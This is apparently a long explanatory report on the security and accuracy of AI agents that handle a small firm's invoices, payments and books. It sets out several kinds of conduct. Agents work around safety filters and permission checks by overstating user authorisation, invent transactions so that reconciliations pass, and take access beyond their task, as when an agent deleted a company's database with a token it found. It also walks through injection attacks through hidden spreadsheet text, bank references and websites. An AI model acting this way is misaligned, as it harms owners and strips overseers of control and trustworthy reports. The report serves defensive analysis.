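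Attackers who adapt to their target do far better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, and it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 38 of them, with 200 attempts at each. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 96.7% for another self-improving attack, but the attacker was the agent's own user and could rewrite the descriptions of the agent's tools. A stranger who emails an invoice normally cannot do that.

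In that coding test, attacks succeeded only on requests handled by Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when a safety filter flags a request as related to hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Handovers were less common outside coding, occurring in under 10% of runs in the tool-use and computer-use parts of the benchmark. Even so, an owner who selects Fable 5.1 may have some invoices processed by Opus 4.8.

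### From a success rate to one firm's risk

Suppose each malicious document has a chance p of fooling the agent, and the firm receives n such documents. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the firm faces 50 independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

| Chance per malicious document | 10 documents | 50 documents | 200 documents |
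|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 78.2% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The count n includes only malicious documents. If the design firm gets 2,400 invoices a year and one a month contains planted instructions, n is 12. If each malicious invoice has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 11%.

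In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A 1% average could mean that every attack has a 1% chance each time, or that one attack text in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, a fraudster who picks one of those texts at random and sends it 50 times has only a 1% chance of any success, but a working text succeeds all 50 times. The fraudster learns little from repeating a failed attack, but a text that works on one firm's agent may work on thousands of others that use the same model.

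The experiments show this clustering. In FinVault, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 6.7% of the time on average. If the eight attack methods had been independent, at least one would have succeeded against about 43% of the weaknesses, but the actual figure was 26%. In the screen-control test of Opus 4.6, each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. Success would have been almost certain within 30 independent attempts, but only 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The formula overstates the risk when some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

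It can also understate the risk. A fraudster who sees which messages get responses can improve the next one, and a firm that connects a new tool or switches to a weaker model raises p for every later document. The design firm can use the table for a rough sense of scale, but it can't treat 39.5% as a forecast.

A successful attack also doesn't always lead to a financial loss. A model ten times harder to fool makes a loss less likely, but the size of any loss still depends on the limits set at the bank.

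### Restricting tools to the task

Tool filtering withdraws the tools that a task doesn't need. In the version that Alizadeh and colleagues tested, the model itself makes the selection:

1. The user asks for something, such as last month's spending.
2. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools that the request requires.
3. The software hides the rest, so a planted instruction to send an email has no email tool to call.

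The tool filter reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 3.1% on the 16 AgentDojo tasks and to nearly zero on the larger set of 48 tasks. It also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, both with and without an attack, presumably because the model sometimes left out a tool it later needed.

The method works better against some attacks than others. The attacks in this study tried to email data out, and an agent doesn't need email to answer a question about spending, so the email tool can be removed. But if the design firm asks its agent to pay the week's bills, the agent has to keep the payment tool, which is the only tool a fraudster needs to obtain a payment.

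Alizadeh and colleagues compared the filter with three simpler defences. Marking outside data with special delimiters left some attacks successful. Repeating the user's request after every tool call stopped all attacks on the set of 16 tasks, but was much less effective on the set of 48. A classifier that scanned tool results and halted the agent when it found an attack cut the attack success rate to 0% on the smaller set and nearly 0% on the larger one. On the larger set, it also prevented much legitimate work. No defence stopped every attack on the larger set. A claim that a product stopped every attack in a short list of tests is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a different firm's tasks.

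### Checking each call against a written policy

A policy check looks at what the agent is about to do. The design firm's policy might allow payments only to suppliers on its approved list, only up to $500 and only once per invoice number. A check on each call then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, with the payee, amount and invoice number filled in.
2. A program outside the model compares those details with the policy.
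3. The program lets the call through, blocks it or refers it to the owner.

Ordinary code can apply these rules exactly, whatever the invoice caused the model to do. Other rules require judgement, such as whether a payment serves the purpose of the owner's request. A developer can have a second model decide, but that model can also make mistakes. Alizadeh and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that two systems that enforce policies while an agent runs, TaskShield and RTBAS, reduced attack success to single-digit percentages with little loss of usefulness.

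Anthropic uses a related approach in its auto mode. Detectors inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier blocks outgoing calls that look dangerous. Anthropic tested this in a browser with 110 scenarios and 10 attempts at each. Without these safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with none in auto mode. One attack still succeeded against the older Fable 5 in auto mode.

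Zero failures in 110 scenarios is a strong result, but a small failure rate is still possible. If the scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true share of breakable scenarios could be as high as 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level. Both layers were switched on together, so the separate effect of the check on outgoing calls is unknown. The results also cover only attacks, so they don't show how much legitimate work auto mode blocked.

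The coding test with the stronger trained attacker used the detectors for incoming text but not the outgoing check. The detectors lowered the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. At the design firm, a request to pay the printing company's latest invoice would run like this:

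1. A planning model sees the owner's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. A second model reads the invoice. It has no tools and can only fill in the values that the program asks for.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. It would record, for example, that the account number came from a supplier's email.
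4. Before each tool call, the software checks those origins against a policy. The firm could require that account numbers for payments come from its approved supplier list, in which case this payment would stop until the owner intervened.

Planted text can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. This design implements the fixed plan that Dongol's proof requires. It also goes further than the two-session split that Meta's rule allows, because the software keeps tracking each value's origin after the second model extracts it.

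With CaMeL, an invoice can still contain a false amount, and the second model can misread a genuine one. The policy determines whether the wrong amount is paid. If the policy accepts any amount that appears on an invoice, CaMeL will pay a fraudulent amount without violating it.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. The planning model has to write the program before the documents are read, so the design doesn't suit requests such as "deal with whatever this supplier is asking for" well. Someone also has to write the policies, and overly strict ones will keep blocking legitimate payments. When Alizadeh and colleagues published their study, nobody had systematically tested CaMeL against the kind of attack they used, so its protection against data leaks was still uncertain.

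For a small operator, CaMeL is mainly something to look for in a product, since building it takes a developer.

### What an approval step adds

The tests above measure what the agent does when no owner confirms each action. With an approval step, the rate of harmful actions is p × m, where p is the share of malicious documents that lead the agent to propose a harmful action and m is the share of those proposals that the owner approves. With p at 1% and 50 malicious documents, the chance of at least one successful attack is 39.5% if the owner approves everything, about 22% if the owner approves half of the harmful proposals, and about 5% if the owner approves a tenth of them.

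How often the owner misses a harmful prompt probably depends on how many harmless prompts come with it. Suppose the design firm used LLaMA Guard 4, one of the guard models tested in FinVault, to decide which of 1,000 incoming documents needed the owner's attention, and one of the documents was malicious. At the rates in the FinVault test, the guard would flag about 299 harmless documents and have a 39% chance of missing the malicious one. GPT-OSS-Safeguard would flag about 121 harmless documents and have a 78% chance of missing the malicious one. Even a careful owner would learn that the alarms are nearly always false.

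Asking for approval at every step has a similar effect. If the agent makes four tool calls for each of 200 monthly bills, the owner gets 800 prompts a month. Asking only about payments reduces this to 200, and asking only about payments to new or changed payees might leave ten. The owner can phone ten suppliers, but a bank cap and the list of approved payees must then limit the damage from errors in the other 190 payments.

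The information in an approval prompt matters as much as the number of prompts. In Gray Swan's contest, attackers tried to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An owner therefore can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did or is about to do. The approval prompt should take the payee, account number and amount directly from the pending tool call. Some released products have had prompts that hid the dangerous part of an action, so even an attentive owner could approve it unknowingly.

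An agent may also bypass the approval step without any attacker. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model in rare cases worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These events made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A bank that requires the owner's confirmation on a separate device would still stop such a payment.

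Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, so a classifier now makes many of the decisions that would otherwise interrupt the user. That may be safer than relying on a person who has stopped reading the prompts. But the design firm's owner has information about its payments that no classifier has, such as whether anyone ordered the printing.

### What simulations cannot show about real firms

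The largest unknown for the design firm is n, the number of malicious documents it will receive. Researchers supply the attacks in a simulation, so the results can't show how many fraudsters plant instructions in real invoices or how they choose their targets. Without n, the firm can't calculate its yearly risk, even with an accurate success rate.

Benchmark attacks can also be stronger or weaker than those a firm would face. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, so they are probably more effective than an average fraudster's first attempt. But a benchmark's attacks are fixed, while a determined person can invent new ones. Anthropic finds that human security researchers consistently outperform automated systems at inventing attacks. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team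 describes prompt injection as a problem that can't be solved once and for all. A low attack success rate measured in September may not hold against new attacks the following spring.

Simulated books are simpler than real ones. AgentDojo's banking agent has 11 tools and invented data, while Intuit's connector alone has 144 tools, and a real ledger contains years of inconsistent supplier names and half-finished entries. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios differ from working financial systems in scale and complexity. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of security in financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also find that researchers have validated many defences only on simplified benchmarks.

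Models may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and found signs that it sometimes recognised an evaluation without saying so. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low.

Attack success rates don't measure how much harm an attack would do to a business. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, an attack that extracted the customer's city counted the same as one that extracted the password. FinVault also gives equal weight to every successful attack, whatever the damage. If the few attacks that work on the model with the lowest success rate are the ones that move money, a firm that chooses it could lose more than it would with another model.

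The attack tests also leave out errors that agents make without being attacked, such as booking a genuine invoice to the wrong account or entering it twice.

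## Experiments: how accurately AI keeps the books

When an agent books an invoice to the wrong account, the error appears in every report that uses that account. In tests from late 2026, the best models got about nine in ten short accounting tasks right. On longer month-end tasks, where a model has to find the evidence itself, the best models met about 70% of the grading criteria and rarely got a whole task right.

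### Reconciliation and the month-end close

To reconcile a bank account, a bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank's list of transactions and explains every difference. If the design firm's ledger shows $58,200 and the bank shows $62,200, the bank may not yet have processed a $4,000 payment to the printing company.

The month-end close is the wider routine that finishes a month's books. The bookkeeper reconciles each account, adds costs the firm has incurred but not yet been billed for, and spreads payments such as an annual insurance premium over the months they cover. January's closing balances then become February's opening balances. If January's ledger lacks a $300 bank fee, February's opening bank balance is $300 too high, and whoever closes February has to separate that error from any new differences.

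### Results from late 2026

The hardest current test comes from Mercor, a company that sells test and training data for AI. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes 100 tasks at ten simulated companies, each with its own accounts, spreadsheets and PDFs. The agent gets a short request without a list of files or a method, and needs an average of 7.5 files per task. Accountants wrote the 1,475 pass-or-fail criteria. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon first, with 71.5% of criteria met, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (70.7%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (70.4%). The margins of error are about five points either way, so these three are effectively tied.

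A model can meet most of a task's criteria without completing the task. Mercor concludes that agents cannot yet reliably close the books, because even the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reported completion rates in July, when the test had 160 tasks and the top score was 56.4%. Each model attempted every task eight times. No model got more than 21.5% of tasks fully right at least once, or more than 2.6% fully right all eight times. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model succeeded fully on any attempt. The test has changed since then, so the rise in the top score from 56.4% to 71.5% may partly reflect different tasks. The designers also selected for material on which three leading models had scored badly, which makes the test harder than an average month at a small firm.

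Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models. Reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of each model's failures, and none of the failures were in the use of tools. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted donations because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission. In another, a law firm had recorded as an ordinary expense $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees that should have been recorded as an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 saw that the asset account's zero balance matched the ledger and concluded that the account needed no correction, but the balance was zero because of the error.

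Scores are much higher on *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, a set of 101 shorter tasks from DualEntry, which sells accounting software. In a typical task, the model has to decide which account a $450 payment to Staples belongs in, or reconcile a bank balance of $8,200 with a ledger balance of $9,700, given a $1,500 deposit in transit. In the current round, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 91.1% of tasks.

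Argon's two scores probably differ largely because the tests vary in how much the model must find out for itself, though they are also graded differently. At the design firm, entering a clear supplier bill is close to a DualEntry task, while working out in January which unbilled costs belong to December is closer to a Mercor task.

DualEntry's results for individual areas are based on few tasks. Kimi K3 scored highest on the month-end close, with 91.7% against Argon's 83.3%, but that area has only 12 tasks, so the difference is one task. On bank reconciliation, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed all 12 tasks and Argon passed nine. A model passes a task if it succeeds in at least two of three runs, and an answer can pass even if some details are wrong. Argon passed 86.1% of tasks in all three runs.

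The spring results were lower. Bacudo (2026) reported in *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high* that GPT-5.4 led 19 models in March with 77.3%. Nestares (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* that Claude Opus 4.7 reached 79.2% in April. It scored 92% each on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but only 50% on the month-end close. Models have very likely improved at the close since then, but the rise from 50% to 91.7% is a poor measure of how much, because DualEntry warns against combining incompatible versions of its test in one ranking.

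A newer model does not always keep better books. In *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, Abaza (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% in DualEntry's August round, while the later Opus 5 scored 72.3%. An owner who has checked an agent's work for months should check it again after the provider changes the model.

### A year of one company's books

In the tests above, an agent never has to work for long with its own earlier mistakes. Mercor's companies stop at one month-end, and DualEntry gives each model a freshly restored test company. AccountingBench, which the New York research team Penrose Labs published in July 2025, instead used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. A certified public accountant's version of the same books was the standard for correct answers.

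The agents' tools included one for writing new tools in Python, according to a list quoted in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage. The agents could therefore calculate in code, so weak mental arithmetic alone does not explain what followed.

After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later in the year, they differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) attributes the growing errors to the models putting some transactions in the wrong category and recording others before they had understood the source data. The models then struggled to undo these entries and eventually stopped trying to correct the books.

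The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Penrose explains that a model could pass a check by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up, although its instructions explicitly prohibited this. At the design firm, an agent that can't find the missing $300 bank fee could post an invented $300 expense, and the two balances would agree. Someone who matched the ledger to the bank's list line by line would catch the false entry, but if the firm checked only the totals, it would miss the entry and carry it into February.

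These models are now old, and their successors do much better on single tasks. It is unclear whether the successors would still drift over a year, because neither of the late-2026 tests runs that long.

### How often people make the same mistakes

An owner choosing between an agent and a bookkeeper also needs to know how often people get entries wrong. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave simplified versions of four Mercor tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

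This doesn't mean that a firm's regular bookkeeper gets most things wrong, because the task writers had built in traps to catch AI models, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. They expected a junior accountant to get only 30%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and had not worked with the company before. Still, the perfect score, compared with 71.5% on Mercor's full test, suggests that an agent is far more dependable when the owner gives it a bounded task with clear instructions than when the owner asks it to "close the month".

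Everyday classification gives a closer comparison. In *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026), 12 accountants and final-year accounting students sorted 2,000 real transactions into the accounts that each business used. Their choices matched the reviewed answer 79.1% of the time. Three people saw each transaction, and for 10.4% of transactions they all chose different accounts, so some of the "errors" were judgement calls. The best general model scored 78.8% on the same transactions. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a later round in which five general models did better than the people. The best scored 81%, or 87% with extra context and tools. Digits sells accounting software, and its own product came first in both rounds.

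If the design firm has 200 transactions a month, 87% accuracy would leave 26 in the wrong account, 81% would leave 38, and the human rate would leave about 42. The human rate comes from outsiders who saw only a description, an amount and a list of accounts, so a bookkeeper who has known the firm for years should do better. But human entries also need review, and an owner who has never checked the bookkeeper's work can't compare the bookkeeper's error rate with the agent's.

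### A $12,000 workstation in the wrong account

Suppose the design firm buys a $12,000 video workstation on 2 January. The firm expects to use it for five years, so it should record the workstation as equipment and count $2,400 as a cost each year. The invoice lists it as "computer hardware and accessories", and the agent books it under computer supplies, which counts the whole $12,000 as a cost immediately.

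| Figure at the end of the year | Correct books | The agent's books |
|---|---|---|
| Cost counted this year | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Profit | $48,000 | $38,400 |
| Tax estimate at 25% | $12,000 | $9,600 |
| Workstation's value among the firm's assets | $9,600 | $0 |

The tax line assumes that tax rules spread the cost over the same five years. US rules often let a small firm deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year, in which case the lower estimate may happen to be right.

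The error still affects the loan application. Suppose the firm wants a loan with payments of $36,000 a year, and the bank requires a profit of at least 1.25 times that, or $45,000. The firm's true profit meets the requirement, but the profit in its books falls short. The reverse error, booking ordinary supplies as equipment, would inflate the profit and could lead the owner to give the bank false figures. After making the profit too low in the first year, the original mistake makes it too high in each of the next four, when the books omit a $2,400 cost.

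Draft-only access gives the owner the earliest chance to catch the error, before it reaches a report. The draft shows the dealer's name, the amount and the account, but an owner who checks only the name and the amount will approve it. Checking the account on every purchase above, say, $2,500 would bring this one to the owner's attention without adding much work.

The bank reconciliation at the end of January would miss a $12,000 computer purchase wrongly recorded as computer supplies, because the bank and the ledger both show $12,000 paid to the dealer. Reconciliation finds payments that the agent recorded twice, left out or entered with the wrong amount, but the bank has no record of which account a purchase belongs in. Comparing January with earlier months would work better. If the firm usually spends $300 a month on computer supplies, $12,300 stands out. The comparison works less well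 for small, regular errors, such as a $60 software subscription filed under travel every month, because no month looks unusual.

Locking a period, so that the accounting program blocks changes to a finished month, would not catch the error either. If the owner locks January without noticing the entry, the error stays in the books. But the lock does prevent the agent from quietly changing January's figures after the owner has sent them to a lender. When the firm's accountant finds the mistake in April, the correction has to be a new April entry that anyone can see.

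### What this means for write access

One small test did give a model write access to software holding a firm's real transactions. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) had the open-weight model GLM 5.2 enter 59 transactions from his own company, which makes bookkeeping software, and prepare its quarterly UK VAT return. The net figure was within 7 pence of the one on the return people had prepared, and the model cost $2.73 to run. However, staff had already found the invoices and written notes on anything the documents didn't explain. A correct VAT total is also weak evidence that the accounts behind it are correct. The workstation error would normally leave the total unchanged, because the tax on the purchase is the same in either account.

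For a firm of this size, write access saves little time over draft-only access. People in the study by Hapke and colleagues took about 34 seconds to classify a transaction. At that speed, the design firm's owner could check the account on all 200 monthly drafts in just under two hours, and most drafts should go faster. The case for write access is stronger at a bookkeeping practice with dozens of clients because it saves more hours there, but more errors also go unreviewed.

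A reviewer needs to open the source document, because the invoice cited in a draft entry may not be the one that supports it. In *FinBalance* (2026), a test in which models build journal entries from several documents at once, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Prompts that pressed the models to cite correctly made almost no difference. The models could also write correct entries and still add them up into a wrong balance sheet, so the owner should take totals from the accounting program's reports, not the agent's summary.

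The invented entries in AccountingBench are a reason to separate reconciliation from posting. An agent with read-only access can list the differences between the ledger and the bank, but it can't post entries to hide them. The owner or bookkeeper then decides what each difference is.

Agents may do better under review than any of these scores suggest. In a field study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, summarised by MIT Sloan, accountants who used AI software closed the month 7.5 days sooner than others and kept ledgers with 12% more detail. The accountants stayed in charge and moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to tasks such as client communication and quality checks. The added detail doesn't show that the ledgers had fewer errors, and firms that adopt AI early may already be better run.

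Benchek and colleagues excluded tax work and every task that needed a person's input, so their agents could not stop to ask a question. At the design firm, the agent could ask whether the workstation is meant to last for years, and the owner could answer in a few seconds. These scores don't measure how often an agent would recognise that it needs to ask.

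## Case reports: flaws in released products and incidents with real money

Agents have also failed outside tests. Security companies have gotten released spreadsheet and banking assistants to leak data or mislead their users. Agents with real wallets, keys and passwords have given away tokens, deleted a company's database and promised a payment that nobody approved. Most losses with a clear cause began with an agent's mistake rather than an attack, and a limit outside the model would have prevented or reduced them.

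### Spreadsheet agents that sent out financial data

Between November 2025 and May 2026, PromptArmor showed that three spreadsheet agents could leak a company's financial data. All three cases were demonstrations, with no known victims. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, and its overview of the risks, *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, ends with an offer to monitor customers' AI vendors.

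In each demonstration, a user had a confidential financial model open and added a table of industry statistics from an outside source. The table contained instructions in text the same colour as its background. When the user asked the agent to work with both, the agent followed the hidden instructions and collected figures from the confidential model.

Two of the agents then wrote a formula that loads an image from a web address, with the figures added to the end of the address. Loading the image sent the figures to the attacker's server. The third agent ran a script the attacker had written.

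| Product | Approval step | How the data left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel, November 2025 | Yes, but the prompt didn't show the formula | Image formula | Anthropic added a warning that displays the formula |
| Ramp's Sheets AI, February 2026 | None | Image formula | Ramp fixed the flaw on 16 March |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets, May 2026 | Switched on, but the attack went around it | Script | Only an automated reply from OpenAI by 27 May |

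Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, let its agent edit sheets without asking, so the user had no chance to stop the formula. According to PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, its researchers reported the flaw to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and sent two reminders. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, saying the report had arrived while it was changing its disclosure programme, and fixed the flaw two days later. Customers had no way to know about the flaw during the 25 days between the report and the fix.

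Claude for Excel did ask for approval, but the prompt was labelled "Add visualization" and described the action as setting a range of cells, which a user who had just requested a chart would expect. Excel can warn before a workbook contacts an outside server, but PromptArmor's *CellShock* lists at least five situations in which it doesn't, including when the user created the workbook on their own computer. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the image had loaded, treated it as an error and replaced it with an ordinary chart, which erased the visible trace of the leak.

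Anthropic introduced its new warning within a week of PromptArmor's first test. When PromptArmor tested again, the warning didn't always appear, and it didn't display invisible characters, which can also carry stolen data. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted the hidden text much better, but the older Sonnet 4.5 was still available and still followed it.

The flaw in ChatGPT for Google Sheets was the most serious of the three. The extension had more than 185,000 downloads in under a month. The attacker's script ran with the permissions the user had given the extension, so it could open other workbooks in the same account. In PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, the script found a link to a budget in the first workbook, copied that file too, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks. The attack worked even when the user had switched off automatic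 edits, and pressing "stop" in the sidebar did not end a script that was already running. An attacker could also use the same method to cover the sidebar with a copy they controlled and ask the user to log in again.

The changes Ramp and Anthropic made support PromptArmor's account of their products. For the OpenAI extension, the evidence is PromptArmor's own demonstration, including its server logs.

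None of the three products blocked outgoing requests while confidential figures and outside text were in the same session. PromptArmor advises companies to restrict the Excel features that contact the internet and to keep outside material out of workbooks that hold sensitive data. The design firm could follow the second recommendation by putting industry benchmarks in a separate file. This would have helped less with the Google Sheets extension, because the script could move from one workbook to another.

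The protection an approval setting gives also depends on which actions each approval covers. According to PromptArmor, users of GPT for Excel and Sheets approve edits once per session, and that approval permits many later edits. An owner who approves a harmless change could therefore let a harmful one through later in the session without another approval.

### Instructions in a bank transfer and on websites

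Thomas Vissers and Tim Van hamme of the security company Blue41 have shown in practice that a bank reference can carry planted text, as suggested earlier (*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, 2026). They sent €0.02 to an account at bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and wrote instructions in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked the bank's AI assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a phishing message tailored to the customer. Vissers and Van hamme point out that the attacker needed only the account details and two cents.

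The attack relied on the customer trusting a message inside the bank's own app more than an email from a stranger, and did not require the assistant to move any money. This was another demonstration by a company that sells protection, Blue41, which worked with bunq to secure the assistant. The missing limit was a separation between the bank's data, such as the amount, and the text typed by the payer.

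Criminals have also started hiding instructions for AI agents on websites. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found live sites of this kind. One offered a supposed programming library and included instructions for agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the person behind it to ten code repositories tied to similar sites, some of which demanded money to settle copyright disputes.

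Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool and ran it with 26 models, four of which made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the website requested, so there is no sign that the trick had worked on a real agent. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose amounts of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. A list of approved payees would block all such payments, while a spending cap would only limit the total loss.

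### Lobstar Wilde: the whole wallet for a $320 request

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, announced that he had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in it and told it to make no mistakes. Within days, the agent sent a stranger tokens worth about $441,000 on paper.

The extra money came from strangers, who created a token named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token for people who begged on social media. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, describes how that habit emptied the wallet of the token:

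1. The agent's session crashed because the name in one tool call exceeded a limit of 200 characters. The software normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.
2. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up its habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that the wallet already held about 52 million of them.
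3. A stranger asked for four units of the cryptocurrency Solana, about $320, for an uncle's tetanus treatment.
4. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and checked the balance only afterwards. It took all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them.

Pash first suspected a prompt injection but found none. The stranger's story was probably false, but the agent would have lost only about $300 if it had carried out its plan correctly.

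The headline figure exaggerates the loss. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes and got around $40,000, because there were too few buyers at the quoted price. The publicity then increased trading in the token, and the fees took the agent's wallet above $300,000. If a business sent dollars to the wrong account, they would be worth their full value to the recipient, and publicity would not generate trading fees for the business.

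A cap on each transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have stopped the payment. Infobae names transfer limits and staged approvals as the missing safeguards, and notes that nobody could cancel the transfer once the blockchain had processed it. The instruction to make no mistakes could not replace these safeguards because the agent had no way to recognise its mistake.

A bookkeeping agent that doesn't handle cryptocurrency could fail in the same way. If its session crashed after it paid the $4,000 printing bill but before it marked the bill as paid, a new session would see the bill as unpaid and might pay it again. A payment service that rejects a second payment for the same invoice number would prevent this, even if the agent had no memory of the first payment.

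### PocketOS: a key that opened too much

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its programming agent deleted the company's main database in nine seconds. The cause was an access token whose permissions weren't usefully limited. An accounting connection can have the same flaw, although the system in this case wasn't a financial one.

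Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a login detail did not match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent searched for a token to do so and found one in an unrelated file. He had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete anything in the company's account at its hosting provider, Railway.

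The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. One command deleted the live data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS's newest other usable backup was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and emails, which survived because other companies held them.

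Neither PocketOS's written rules against destructive actions nor Cursor's own stopped the agent. A confirmation prompt in Cursor's tool for managing the host, Railway, might not have helped either, because the agent used the token to call Railway directly.

Crane and Railway disagree about part of the cause. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both agree that this token could reach the whole account.

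Railway also limited its safeguard against mistaken deletions to its website. A person who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command had no such period. The command was dangerous whoever used it. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asks for help after losing a database on 13 April, and an employee replies that the deletion is immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to programs after the PocketOS case (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

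Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS got its data back after Crane published his account. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but for more than 30 hours it could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

It would have helped to restrict the token to web addresses, delay deletions, and keep a backup that the token couldn't reach. The design firm has a similar weakness if it runs Intuit's local connector, because an agent that can open files on that laptop could find the token while working on something else. An export of the ledger stored where the agent can't reach it would at least let the firm rebuild its books.

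### aixbt: an unreliable account from the agent

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which he presents as a confession. The reply fits the other evidence, but a model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, and the explanation can be fluent but wrong.

In March 2025, someone stole 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000, from aixbt, a cryptocurrency trading account that its makers present as an AI agent. The account posted that somebody had "baited" it into sending the money, and gave the loss as 30 ether. A member of the team said that nobody had tricked the model and that an intruder had instead got into the dashboard that controls the agent and queued two malicious replies. The account then stopped claiming that it had been fooled and promised better security after a server move.

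The team had a motive to defend its agent, and Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* questions even the claim that aixbt is an AI. Still, the team could examine its own systems, and the agent's posts were inconsistent from the start. If the team is right, the dashboard login needed better protection. A cap on transfers was also missing, and it would have reduced the loss under either explanation.

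For a small operator, the equivalent of that dashboard is the account where the owner sets up the agent. Someone who steals its login can give the agent new instructions or approve its payments without using prompt injection. A firm that protects its bank login with a second factor but not its AI account is still exposed to this attack.

### A $50,000 bill and a promise made overnight

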